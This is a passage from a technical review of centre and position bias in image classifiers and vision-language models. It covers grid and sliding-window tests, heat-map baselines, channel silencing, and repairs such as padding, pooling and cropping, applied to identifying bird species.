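where x is the picture's embedding, each column of C is the embedding of one word, and λ sets the penalty for using more or larger weights. For a photograph with a dog in the centre and a table, the top words included "table" (0.121), "dog" (0.034) and "puppy" (0.018). With the dog at the side, "table" rose to 0.145 and both dog words dropped out of the list.

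The embedding may still have contained some trace of the dog, because the penalty sets small weights to exactly zero, so a concept that has only weakened can disappear from the list. In the grid pictures, the weight and rank of the word for the object fell as the object moved outwards, which looks more like weakening than complete loss.

Chew and colleagues also mapped the attention in the last layer. The class token's attention was mostly on the middle of the picture, while some patches' attention still covered objects near the edge. They conclude that the patches contain information about off-centre objects, but that it gets lost when the model pools the patches into the class token. The maps are only examples, and a high attention weight doesn't show what information passed between two places. Pooling into a class token also can't fully explain the bias, since Chew and colleagues note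 that models without a class token have it too.

### Two repairs with mixed results

If the class token misses objects that the patches contain, directing more attention to those objects should help. Chew and colleagues tried this in two ways without retraining the models.

For visual prompting, the researchers used a separate detector to find the objects and drew red boxes around them. Across the 17 models, average accuracy on the off-centre furniture photographs rose by 7.7 points. One version of EVA02 improved from 33.5% to 73.5%, but OpenAI's ViT-B/32 fell from 31.9% to 21.8%. Average accuracy on the central photographs fell from 70.1% to 63.2%, which accounts for almost half of the reduction in the gap between central and off-centre accuracy. With single objects, the boxes widened the average gap from 3.45 points to 4.80. At that size, a red outline may hide or distort part of the object.

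For attention redistribution, they changed the last layer so that the class token could no longer draw on itself, and scaled up its attention to the patches to make up the difference:

new weight of patch j = old weight of patch j / sum of the old weights of all patches.

On the furniture photographs, this raised off-centre accuracy by an average of 8.9 points across the four models tested. The gain was 17.3 points for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 but only 0.6 for its ViT-L/14.

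However, the formula multiplies every patch's weight by the same number. Suppose, with invented figures, that the class token gives half its attention to itself, 40% to the central patches and 10% to those at the edge. Afterwards the central patches get 80% and the edge patches 20%, which is still four times as much for the centre. The method makes the model rely more on the patches without favouring the edge. The results fit this, since average accuracy on the central photographs also rose, by 4.6 points, and the average gap with single objects barely changed (from 3.45 to 3.43 points). The repair therefore supports the idea that the class token discards useful information, but it is weak evidence that pooling causes the centre bias.

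### A test that favoured the edges

Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, found nearly the opposite. They divided pictures into seven segments, moved one segment through all seven positions, and filled the rest with CLIP's average colour. They measured how often the model matched the picture to its caption. When each segment stayed in its original place, the middle one was the most useful, as expected from photographer bias. But when they moved a segment around, Long-CLIP, a version trained on longer captions, usually did best with it in the first or last position.

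The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Only one segment was visible, so the model couldn't favour a central object over it. The segments were also pieces of a scene, not whole objects. A middle piece has an artificial edge on both sides and an end piece has only one, which could make the end positions easier. The result still disagrees with Chew and colleagues' single-object test and is a reason not to assume that every CLIP model does best in the centre on every task.

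Training with captions seems to matter. In the same kind of test on ImageNet classes, an ordinary ResNet-50 was about equally accurate at every position, while CLIP's version of ResNet-50 did better at both ends. Wu and Albreiki also found that CLIP ViT-L/14 did fairly well when a segment was in its original place, though usually not as well as at the ends. The model may have learned where things normally appear, which for birds might include ducks low in the frame.

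### Models that answer questions about pictures

A multimodal model such as GPT-5 or Qwen3-VL passes the output of a vision encoder to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. The language model normally receives the image patches as a sequence and uses causal attention, so each patch can use information from earlier patches but not later ones. The subject's position in the frame could therefore affect the answer even if the vision encoder handled every part of the frame equally well.

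In *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2026) arranged pictures in a three-by-three grid and asked whether any of them matched a caption. Using 10,000 picture-caption pairs, they moved the matching picture through all nine cells.

| Model | Centre cell | Average of the outer cells | Worst cell | Best cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3n-E4B | 91.6% | 89.0% | 86.8% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.7% | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% |
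| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.8% | 72.6% | 68.0% | 76.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 81.8% | 84.3% | 81.8% | 87.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 65.9% | 71.4% | 65.9% | 77.8% |

Position changed scores by 4 to 12 points, but only Gemma3n did best in the centre. The central picture had eight neighbours and a corner picture only three, so crowding may have cancelled out some advantage of the centre. The task was also easier than identifying a species, because the model only had to find a matching picture among others.

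Zhu and colleagues attribute the differences to causal attention in the language model. They found that the vision encoder's output was about equally similar to the caption wherever they put the picture on a white background. This test is coarse, because a single similarity score can hide changes in detail and a blank background contains no other objects that could interfere. Their remedy, which adds the average of all the image tokens to each token, made accuracy higher and more even. However, they fine-tuned the altered models and compared them with the original ones, so the extra training may explain part of the gain. Every grid also contained a matching picture, so a model could score higher just by answering "yes" more often.

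A more recent paper, *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026), shows that the vision encoder can't be ruled out as a source of position effects in general. Changing only the encoder's position code, not the picture, changed most answers to left-right questions in three models from the Qwen and InternVL families, although some answers changed simply because the encoder was disturbed. The paper found no sign that the language model used its own position information for these questions. Telling left from right is a different task from recognising an object, so both explanations may be correct for the tasks studied.

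Other tests show no single pattern. In *Can't Find Waldo* (2026), models consistently did worse when the whole picture was in the top-left corner of a larger blank canvas than when it was in the middle. The paper calls this a learned bias towards the centre, but testing one corner isn't enough to distinguish that from a weakness at the top left. In *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked five early models to read three-digit numbers at different positions on a white background. Four had trouble on the right, and Qwen-VL-Chat's score varied by 58 points between positions, although it was nearly perfect in most of them.

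Some of the variation comes from small shifts of the whole picture, not from the subject being near the edge. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted 560 pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels, with the part pushed off one side reappearing on the other. At least one shift changed GPT-4o's answer for 19% of the pictures and Gemini 2.0 Flash's for 17%. Both models are now old, but a test of any newer model also needs to include small shifts as a baseline.

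### The habit of describing the left side first

In *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Chaudhary, Goyal and colleagues (2025) showed models two pictures side by side and asked for a description. Qwen2.5-VL-7B described the left one first in 97% of 100 cases. A model fine-tuned on Arabic, which is written from right to left, did the same. The researchers conclude that reading direction isn't the main cause, but they acknowledge that fine-tuning may not have changed what the model learned in its original training.

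They tested only those two models with a neutral request. They asked the others for descriptions in each direction and compared the lengths, and the results varied. GPT-5 Nano's descriptions of pictures of objects were almost the same length in both directions, but for pairs of screenshots it wrote about 180 characters more when asked to go from right to left.

None of this shows that models recognise things on the left more accurately, but it can still distort a bird test. If a picture has a robin on the left and a wren on the right, and the tester scores only the first species named, a model that names the robin first will appear to miss the wren even if it names both birds correctly.

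### Naming a bird at the edge

There seems to be no published test that moves a whole bird around the frame and asks CLIP or a current multimodal model to identify its species. The large gaps in the furniture photographs are a poor guide to results for a lone bird, because the wrong caption in those tests could describe the object in the middle. When every caption names a bird species, no caption describes an empty lawn in the middle. The single-object gaps of 2 to 4.5 points are more relevant, but those tests used broad classes, which can hide confusion between similar species.

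Low overall accuracy is another problem, because it leaves little room for a gap between centred and off-centre birds. On 31,885 photographs that Lawrence and colleagues considered identifiable, GPT-5 named the right species for 10.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 12.7%, CLIP ViT-L/14 for 7.7%, and BioCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on pictures of living things, for 17.0%. Newer multimodal models may do better. Scoring by genus leaves more room, since GPT-5 named the right genus 45.6% of the time. Giving the models a short list of possible species would also help.

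The question needs to be worded the same way at every position, because Lawrence and colleagues found that equivalent wordings could change a model's refusal rate from 3% to 23%. Refusals should be counted separately from wrong species, because refusing more often when birds are at the edge is a different fault from misidentifying them. The task may also affect which part of a picture a model focuses on. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), the points that Qwen and Gemma models chose in a picture were biased towards the centre when the models had no particular goal, but not when they were searching for a target. "Describe this picture" may therefore produce a larger centre bias than "What species is the bird?"

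Cropping can improve an answer even when it doesn't enlarge the subject. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) compared whole pictures with overlapping tiles at the same scale. Models found 6 to 37 percentage points more of the small targets with tiles, because each tile contained less to search. The gains were clear for four of the eight models. Newer models had less to gain, since GPT-6.1 already found 91% of the targets in whole pictures and Claude Opus 5.5 found 76%, compared with 49% for GPT-5.6. A test of position in such a model should therefore use centred and off-centre pictures that contain the same amount of scenery and show the bird at the same size.

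## Finding the cause by looking inside the model and by retraining it

Moving a bird around the frame shows where a classifier does worse, but different causes can produce the same drop. A tester who has the model's weights can also check which parts of a picture raised the score for a species, or switch off parts of the network and repeat the test. If the tester can retrain the model, they can remove one suspected cause and see whether the drop disappears.

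### Why a bright middle proves little

A heat map colours a picture by how much each part contributed to a label. One common method, class activation mapping (CAM), suits networks that end in global average pooling. If h_c(i) is the value of feature map c in cell i, and w_c is the weight linking that map to "northern cardinal", CAM gives each cell the value

M(i) = Σ_c w_c · h_c(i).

The network's score for "northern cardinal" is the average of M(i) over all cells plus a constant, so the map shows how much each cell contributes to that score.

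When the cardinal is in the middle, the map is usually bright in the middle. This could be because the network responds to the bird or because it responds to whatever is in the centre. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* measures how well a map can locate objects without any network. Its baseline is a fixed blob, brightest at the centre of the frame and fading evenly in every direction.

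The paper scores the blob and the heat maps in the same way. It keeps the pixels above a threshold, draws a box around the largest connected patch, and compares that box with the bird's bounding box. The result counts as correct if the area the boxes share is at least half the area they cover together. One threshold, the best for the whole test set, applies to every picture, so the blob always gives the same box in the middle.

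| Source of the box | CUB-200-2011 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed central blob | 59.7% | 52.5% |
| CAM, VGG | 71.1% | 61.1% |
| CAM, InceptionV3 | 62.1% | 65.3% |
| CAM, ResNet-50 | 73.2% | 64.2% |
| Networks trained on a few hand-drawn boxes per class, average | 92.0% | 66.3% |

On birds, the Inception maps beat the blob by only 2.4 points, even though the researchers had used hand-drawn boxes to choose the training settings. With random settings, the CUB maps from CAM and five related methods scored below the blob in 66% of cases. The earlier *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) also found a small difference on ImageNet, where a central box had a localisation error of 46.3%, against 41.7% for a map based on gradients, which measure how strongly each pixel affects the score.

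The blob does well partly because the birds are large. Suppose a bird's box is a square with sides of length s, and a box of the same size lies a distance d to one side. The shared area divided by the combined area is

(s − d) / (s + d),

which is at least one half as long as d is no more than s/3. A square box covering 40% of the picture, about the median for CUB-200-2011, has sides 0.63 times the width of the frame. A central box of that size would still count as correct with the bird 0.21 frame widths to the side, but the bird touches the edge after only 0.18. For an 84-pixel bird at the side of a 224-pixel frame, the overlap is just 9%, so small shifted birds make the score far more informative.

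Testers who calculate this baseline for their own pictures should try blobs of several widths. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) points out that software tries only a fixed list of thresholds, so the width affects the score. If software tried every threshold, the width wouldn't matter, because a blob of any width could produce a central box of any size.

A low score doesn't show that the classifier ignored the bird either. CAM often highlights only the most distinctive part, such as a duck's face, and a box around the face is too small to cover the whole bird. An accurate map can also be brighter on the background than on parts of the bird, for example if water is better evidence for "duck" than a duck's feet are.

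Newer methods find birds much more accurately. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Sampling for Class-Agnostic Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, reached 97.0% on CUB-200-2011. But they trained a network to separate the bird from the background without regard to species, so its maps show where the bird is but not what a species classifier used to identify it.

### Following the map as the bird moves

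A tester can distinguish between the two explanations for a bright middle by shifting the bird. They make a heat map for the correct species at each position in the sliding-window test and check whether the bright area moves with the bird. A simple measure is the distance the map's centre of mass moves, divided by the distance the bird moves. A ratio near 1 means the bright area follows the bird, and a ratio near 0 means the bright area barely moves.

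Faint activity across the background pulls the centre of mass towards the middle, so the ratio can be below 1 even in a network that doesn't depend on position. It helps to check the brightest cell too, though its position is coarse because each cell of a ResNet's map usually covers an area 32 pixels across.

The tester should also keep each map's original values, because the usual rescaling of each map to run from 0 to 1 makes a weak response look as strong as any other. If the classifier's sensitivity depends on position, the map should follow the bird but fade near the edge, and rescaling would hide the fading. If the map stays equally strong and the label still changes, the tester should look at the map for the species the classifier wrongly chose, which may be bright on a feeder that came into view when the window moved.

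To test for central selection, the tester needs maps of pictures with two birds. If a heron at the edge produces a clear "heron" response when it is alone but almost none when a mallard is in the centre, the mallard has suppressed that response. If the "heron" response is unchanged and "mallard" scores higher, the network has registered both birds, but the single label names only one.

Even if a heat map follows the bird perfectly, the classifier may still be using the bird's position as evidence for its class. The value in each cell of the map can reflect both what is there and where the cell is, and the map doesn't separate the two. For Kayhan and van Gemert's pictures of red and green blocks on black, a heat map would probably highlight the blocks, because there was nothing else to highlight, yet one of their networks classified the pictures by how high the blocks were in the frame.

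### Silencing the channels that carry position

A classifier may not use the bird's position even if a probe can recover it from the features. A stronger test is to remove the position information from the features and see whether the classifier's predictions change.

Removing position information from a network requires knowing where the network holds it. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, found that position can survive global average pooling because different channels (feature maps) respond to different places. They trained a ResNet-18 to identify which cell of a seven-by-seven grid contained a small picture, and it was right every time, even though it averaged each channel over the whole frame before its final layer. A network trained with its channels shuffled after pooling, so that the final layer could not match values to channels, scored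 only 21.4%. Shuffling reduced accuracy at naming the object much less, from 82.1% to 69.9%.

They then switched off position channels in DeepLabv3, a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. To find these channels, they compared each channel's average response to a photograph with its average response to the mirror image, and ranked the channels by the size of the difference. They set the highest-ranked of the 2,048 channels to zero and measured how much the predicted regions overlapped the true ones.

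| Channels silenced | Highest-ranked for position | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 100 | 71.9% | 73.4% |
| 500 | 64.7% | 70.5% |

Silencing a quarter of any network's channels is likely to do some damage, so silencing random channels is an essential control. Silencing the position channels lowered performance by 9.3 points, compared with 3.5 for random channels. In another test, silencing channels that responded to pedestrians on the left reduced performance in the left half of the picture more than silencing channels that responded to pedestrians on the right.

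This is good evidence that DeepLabv3 uses position, but position is useful for labelling street scenes, where roads are low in the picture and sky is high. Islam and colleagues also silenced channels in three pedestrian detectors, with a clear effect in one and a small effect in another. They didn't try this on a network that names the main object in a photograph, so we can infer little about bird classifiers from their results.

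Their ranking of channels would also need changing to test for centre bias. Mirroring an image moves a bird from the left edge to the right edge, which is the same distance from the centre, so a channel that responds weakly at both edges would show no difference and rank low. Mirroring also reverses the direction the bird faces, so a channel that responds to left-pointing bills could rank high. Islam and colleagues checked for a similar problem by mirroring the network's kernels too, and got similar results for street scenes.

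Ranking channels using the sliding-window pictures would work better for birds. A position channel is one whose response changes a lot when the same bird moves, but little when different birds appear in the same place. Replacing a position channel's value with its average over all the pictures is less disruptive than setting it to zero, because the later layers may rarely receive a zero from that channel.

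The results should be broken down by species and position in the frame. If the channels help the model identify the species, silencing them should reduce accuracy for ducks low in the frame, where they usually appeared in the training images, and raise it for ducks high in the frame. If accuracy falls equally everywhere, the channels probably carried information about the birds' appearance as well, and the test is inconclusive.

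### Tying position to the label, then swapping it

The most direct way to test whether a network uses position to identify a class is to train it on pictures in which each class appears in a particular place, then swap the places in the test pictures. A network that uses only appearance will do equally well with the original and the swapped places.

Kayhan and van Gemert did this with their red and green blocks, linking the order of the colours to height in the frame. They tested the network without padding and three other treatments of the border. They trained four-layer networks on 2,000 pictures and tested them on 1,000 with the same arrangement and 1,000 with the heights swapped. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

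| Treatment of the border | Same arrangement | Heights swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrap-around padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Full convolution adds enough zeros to apply every weight in the kernel to every pixel, so a three-wide kernel needs two zeros at each end instead of one. With this method or wrap-around padding, the networks could not use height and had to learn the order of the colours. They were less accurate on the original arrangement but far more accurate after the swap. On an even mixture of both arrangements, the zero-padded networks would average 54.1%, barely better than guessing.

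This would not have shown up at all on an ordinary test set, which would have had the same link between height and class as the training set. The two worst networks scored highest on that kind of test.

The link in this experiment was perfect, however, and real collections have much weaker ones. If position and appearance are independent within each species, a classifier that makes the best use of position adds

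log [ Pr(p | y₁) / Pr(p | y₂) ]

to the difference between its scores for species y₁ and y₂ when the bird is at position p. Take the earlier invented collection, in which 90% of feeder birds and 60% of raptors were in the centre. A central position adds log(0.9/0.6) = 0.41 in favour of "feeder bird", and a position away from the centre adds log(0.1/0.4) = −1.39. Moving a feeder bird out of the centre therefore costs it 1.8, enough to change a close decision but not a clear one. With a perfect link, as in the block pictures, the ratio is infinite or zero and position can override any evidence from appearance.

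Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, similarly trained a VGG16 network on handwritten letters that each appeared in only one part of the frame. They divided the frame into nine areas and showed only two kinds of letter in each. The training letters covered the whole frame, but the network recognised each letter only in the area where it had appeared.

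Two more of their experiments help to separate the effect of an unfamiliar position from the effect of a position associated with other classes. In one, the top-right quarter of the frame was empty during training, and the network could still recognise some letters there afterwards. In the other, that quarter held the letters T to Z during training, while A to S appeared everywhere else. The network then failed to recognise A to S in the top right. Filling the quarter with other letters did more harm than leaving it empty, as expected if the network uses position as evidence of class. The published accuracies don't show whether the network mistook an A there for one of the letters from T to Z, so a bird test should also record which wrong labels the network gives.

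A bird version could use song sparrows and Lincoln's sparrows in windows cut from wide photographs. One network trains with 90% of the song sparrows on the left of the frame and 90% of the Lincoln's sparrows on the right. A second trains on the same photographs with each species split evenly between the two sides. Left and right are better than top and bottom because moving the window up or down changes how much ground and sky is visible, which would also link the background to the species. The tester must turn off left-to-right flips during training, since they would erase the link between side and species.

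Suppose the two networks get these invented accuracies on new birds:

| | Usual sides | Sides swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the link | 93% | 71% |
| Trained without the link | 86% | 86% |

The first network's accuracy rises or falls by (93 − 71)/2 = 11 points depending on whether position agrees with the species. Its average over both arrangements is 82%, so learning the link between position and species also lowered its accuracy by 4 points on pictures in which position is uninformative.

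This experiment shows what a given model design learns from a link of a given strength between position and species, but not what an existing classifier learned from its own photographs. To get closer to that, the tester can measure the strength of the link in the real collection and train with a link of the same strength. Look-alike species are the best choice, because position matters most when the evidence from appearance is weak.

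### Repairs as tests of cause

Researchers can also retrain the model with a suspected cause removed. If the centre-edge gap then closes, that cause was probably responsible for at least part of it.

| Repair | What it removes or reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training on shifted birds | Lack of practice near the edge, and links between species and place | Retraining, and wide photographs or pasted birds |
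| Other padding | The effect of zeros at the border | Slower training, or false neighbours at the edges |
| Better sampling | Aliasing | A redesigned network |
| Pooling in place of flattening | Separate weights for each place | Information about how the parts are arranged |
| Finding the bird and cropping to it | Most effects of the bird's place in the frame | A second model, which can miss the bird |

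Each repair needs a control network that starts from the same weights and trains for the same number of steps without the repair. Otherwise the extra training could explain any improvement. The test should compare how much accuracy each network loses when the bird moves from the centre to the edge, because a repair can raise accuracy everywhere without changing that loss.

### Training on shifted birds

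Networks can learn to recognise objects in parts of the frame where those objects never appeared during training. Biscione and Bowers trained VGG16 on letters at the left edge of the frame and tested it on the same letters across the whole frame. A version pretrained on ImageNet was right 84% of the time, while one that started from random weights was right 5% of the time, close to chance. They suggest that the pretrained network had learned to handle shifts in position from the random crops used in ImageNet training.

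Further training can undo this. In another experiment, networks learned to recognise computer-rendered objects all over the frame with at least 95% accuracy. After further training with the same objects in only one place, their average accuracy over the whole frame fell to 79.6%. Many bird classifiers are networks trained on ImageNet and then trained further on mostly centred birds, so that last stage could create or enlarge a gap in accuracy between centred and off-centre birds.

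A tester can check by comparing the network before and after the bird training. Accuracy is no use for this, because the original network doesn't have the right species labels, but the features can be compared. Biscione and Bowers use

I = (T − U) / (1 − U),

where T is the average similarity between the features of one item in two places, and U is the average similarity between different items in those places. If T is 0.9 and U is 0.6, I is 0.75. Subtracting U matters because a network that produces nearly the same features for every picture would otherwise look perfectly translation-invariant.

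Training with small shifts can make a network more robust to larger ones. Gunasekar (2022), in *Generalization to translation shifts*, placed 32-pixel pictures in a 48-pixel frame filled with the average colour, so that no part of a picture was cut off when it moved. Random shifts of up to four pixels during training made every type of network tested more robust to shifts of up to eight. In some cases, one or two pixels were enough. But eight pixels is a sixth of the frame's width, so small training shifts may not help with birds at the edge of a photograph.

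Islam and colleagues penalised the network during training when two crops of the same picture produced different pooled features. On CIFAR-100, which has small pictures in 100 classes, the share of pictures whose predicted label stayed the same after a random shift of up to eight pixels rose from 70.1% to 85.6%, with no loss of accuracy. On ImageNet it rose only from 89.5% to 90.2%. The method adds no computation when the network is in use, but each training picture has to pass through the network twice.

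Closing the gap by training on shifted birds doesn't show how the network used position before, or even that it has stopped using position. Gunasekar points out that a network could in principle learn a separate cat detector for every place in the frame and still do well on shifted cats.

Retraining the network on two altered versions of the training set can narrow down the cause. In the first, the tester moves each bird to the position of another bird chosen at random from the whole collection. The birds are as centred as before, but position no longer predicts the species. In the second, the tester also spreads all the birds evenly over the frame. If the first version removes the errors, a link between species and position caused them. If only the second does, the original training set had too few birds near the edge. The birds must be small enough to fit in their new positions.

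### Changing the padding or the sampling

If zeros at the border cause the gap, different padding should reduce it. Kayhan and van Gemert trained ResNets on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on images shifted diagonally by up to 64 pixels. Changing the padding to full convolution raised ResNet-50's average accuracy from 86.4% to 87.9%. Blurring before subsampling, which reduces aliasing, raised it to 87.5%, and both changes together raised it to 88.9%. The combined gain is almost the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the two changes fix largely different problems.

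Full convolution made ResNet-50 about 15% slower to train. It helped most when training pictures were scarce. With 50 pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it raised accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1%, but with the full collection it made little difference. CUB-200-2011 has only about 30 training pictures per species, so padding may matter more there, at least for a network trained from scratch.

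Padding may contribute to the accuracy gap between centred and off-centre birds even if changing it barely helps, because another part of the network could also produce a gap. Biscione and Bowers tried full convolution as a fix for padding in a version of VGG16 and found only a slight improvement on large shifts. That network still had fully connected layers with separate weights for each position, so it could depend on position however the borders were handled.

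Changing how a classifier downsamples its feature maps tests for aliasing separately from other causes. In *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026) downsample each feature map relative to a reference point that moves with the map's content, instead of using a fixed grid. On three small-image datasets, their networks gave the same label after every tested shift and were more accurate than the ordinary versions. Their proof covers wrap-around shifts, in which nothing leaves the frame. If a bird classifier with this kind of downsampling stops changing its labels after one-pixel shifts but keeps its centre-edge gap, something other than aliasing is causing the gap.

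### Pooling in place of flattening

Two studies from 2026 compared networks that flatten their feature maps with networks that pool them. In the VGG-16 study by Alabau-Bosque and colleagues, pooling removed up to about half of the average drop under wrap-around shifts. A network that kept the flattened values but also received pooled values from several depths still had a drop of 9 points, the same as the original network's. Adding information that doesn't depend on position therefore didn't make the network less sensitive to shifts while it still had separate weights for each place.

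Alabau-Bosque and colleagues describe the pooled networks' accuracy as competitive, but the averages they compare include the shifted pictures. Adding each network's average drop to its average accuracy gives its accuracy on unshifted pictures, which is about 73% for the original, 72% with one pooling layer and 69% with pooling at several depths. Pooling therefore lowered accuracy on unshifted pictures by about 1 to 4 points. In the simplest version, it also reduced the number of weights to train from 5.2 million to 82,000.

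The galaxy study found a much larger effect. In *When Does an E(2)-Steerable CNN Guarantee Invariant Galaxy Classification?*, Treny Ortega (2026) trained small convolutional networks to sort 833 radio galaxies into two types, which differ in where in the galaxy the emission is brightest. The pictures were 150 pixels wide with the galaxy in the centre. For the test, Treny Ortega shifted each picture up, down, left and right and filled the gap with zeros.

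| Final stage of the network | Centred | 4-pixel shift | 8-pixel shift | 12-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened | 92.2% | 83.3% | 66.4% | 66.5% |
| Global average pooling | 87.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Rings around the middle of the frame | 91.0% | 89.7% | 86.4% | 78.3% |
| Rings around the galaxy | 89.7% | 89.9% | 90.1% | 89.9% |

Shifting the pictures by 12 pixels, or 8% of the frame's width, lowered the flattened network's accuracy by almost 26 points. Always naming the more common type would have scored 52%. The pooled network's accuracy barely changed, so the shifted pictures still contained enough information to identify the birds, and the zeros in the gap did little harm by themselves. This is a severe test of flattening because the networks were trained only on centred pictures and had no chance to learn about other positions.

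The flattened network was still 5.2 points better than the pooled one on centred galaxies. This advantage need not have come from the galaxy's place in the frame, because averaging the whole map also discards the arrangement of bright and dark areas within the galaxy, which defines the two types. When every galaxy is in the middle, a network with separate weights for each place can learn that arrangement, but what it learns is tied to that position.

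The last two rows of the table support this explanation. The networks in those rows averaged their features over six overlapping rings, which keeps some of their spatial arrangement. After a 12-pixel shift, accuracy fell by 12.7 points when the rings were fixed in the frame, but stayed near 90% when they were centred on the network's own response to the galaxy.

Identifying a bird also depends on where its colours are, since a red crown and a red breast can indicate different species. Pooling loses less of that information in a deep network, whose features can already represent "red crown" before the averaging. A bird classifier that gets worse when pooling replaces flattening may have lost information about where the markings are on the bird, so the drop isn't evidence that it was using the bird's place in the frame.

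Pooling doesn't always solve the problem either. Biscione and Bowers found that VGG16 with global average pooling recognised about 98% of items in new places without earlier training. ResNet-50, which has the same pooling built in, did poorly under the same conditions. Its accuracy formed a checkerboard pattern over the frame, which suggests that subsampling was the cause.

### Finding the bird first

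The last repair is to locate the bird, crop the picture around it and classify the crop. The bird is then always in the middle, so the classifier's dependence on position has little effect.

The crop is useful for testing the cause only if it keeps the bird at its original scale and includes as much scenery as the central picture in the sliding-window test. If the tester cuts it from the wide photograph using the bird's true position, the crop is identical to that central picture, so the gap must disappear. If a detector chooses the crop instead, any gap that returns comes from the detector's mistakes, so the test only measures whether software can find the bird.

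Bird finders can be trained with fairly few labelled photographs. The networks that averaged 92.0% on CUB-200-2011 in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* learned from boxes on 1,000 photographs, about five per species. The galaxy network with moving rings needed no boxes, because it used the centre of its own activity. But a bright neighbour can pull that centre away from the galaxy, and a second bird or a colourful feeder could do the same in a photograph. Singh and colleagues add that methods based on an image's centre of mass can fail when an object moves towards the border, because part of it may leave the frame.

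Centring the bird is also a problem when it is near the edge of an ordinary photograph. If an 84-pixel bird touches the side of the frame, a 112-pixel crop centred on it extends 14 pixels past the edge, and the software has to fill in the missing strip. The alternatives are a tighter crop, which changes the bird's scale when resized, or a crop that leaves the bird off-centre.

The bird finder may have a centre bias too. Wloka and Tsotsos's detector missed small objects more often near the border, and a bird finder trained on 1,000 mostly centred photographs could have the same weakness. Its score on CUB-200-2011 would hardly show this, because a fixed box in the middle finds 59.7% of those birds. The tester should therefore run the bird finder on the shifted pictures and count the birds it misses at each position before using its crops.
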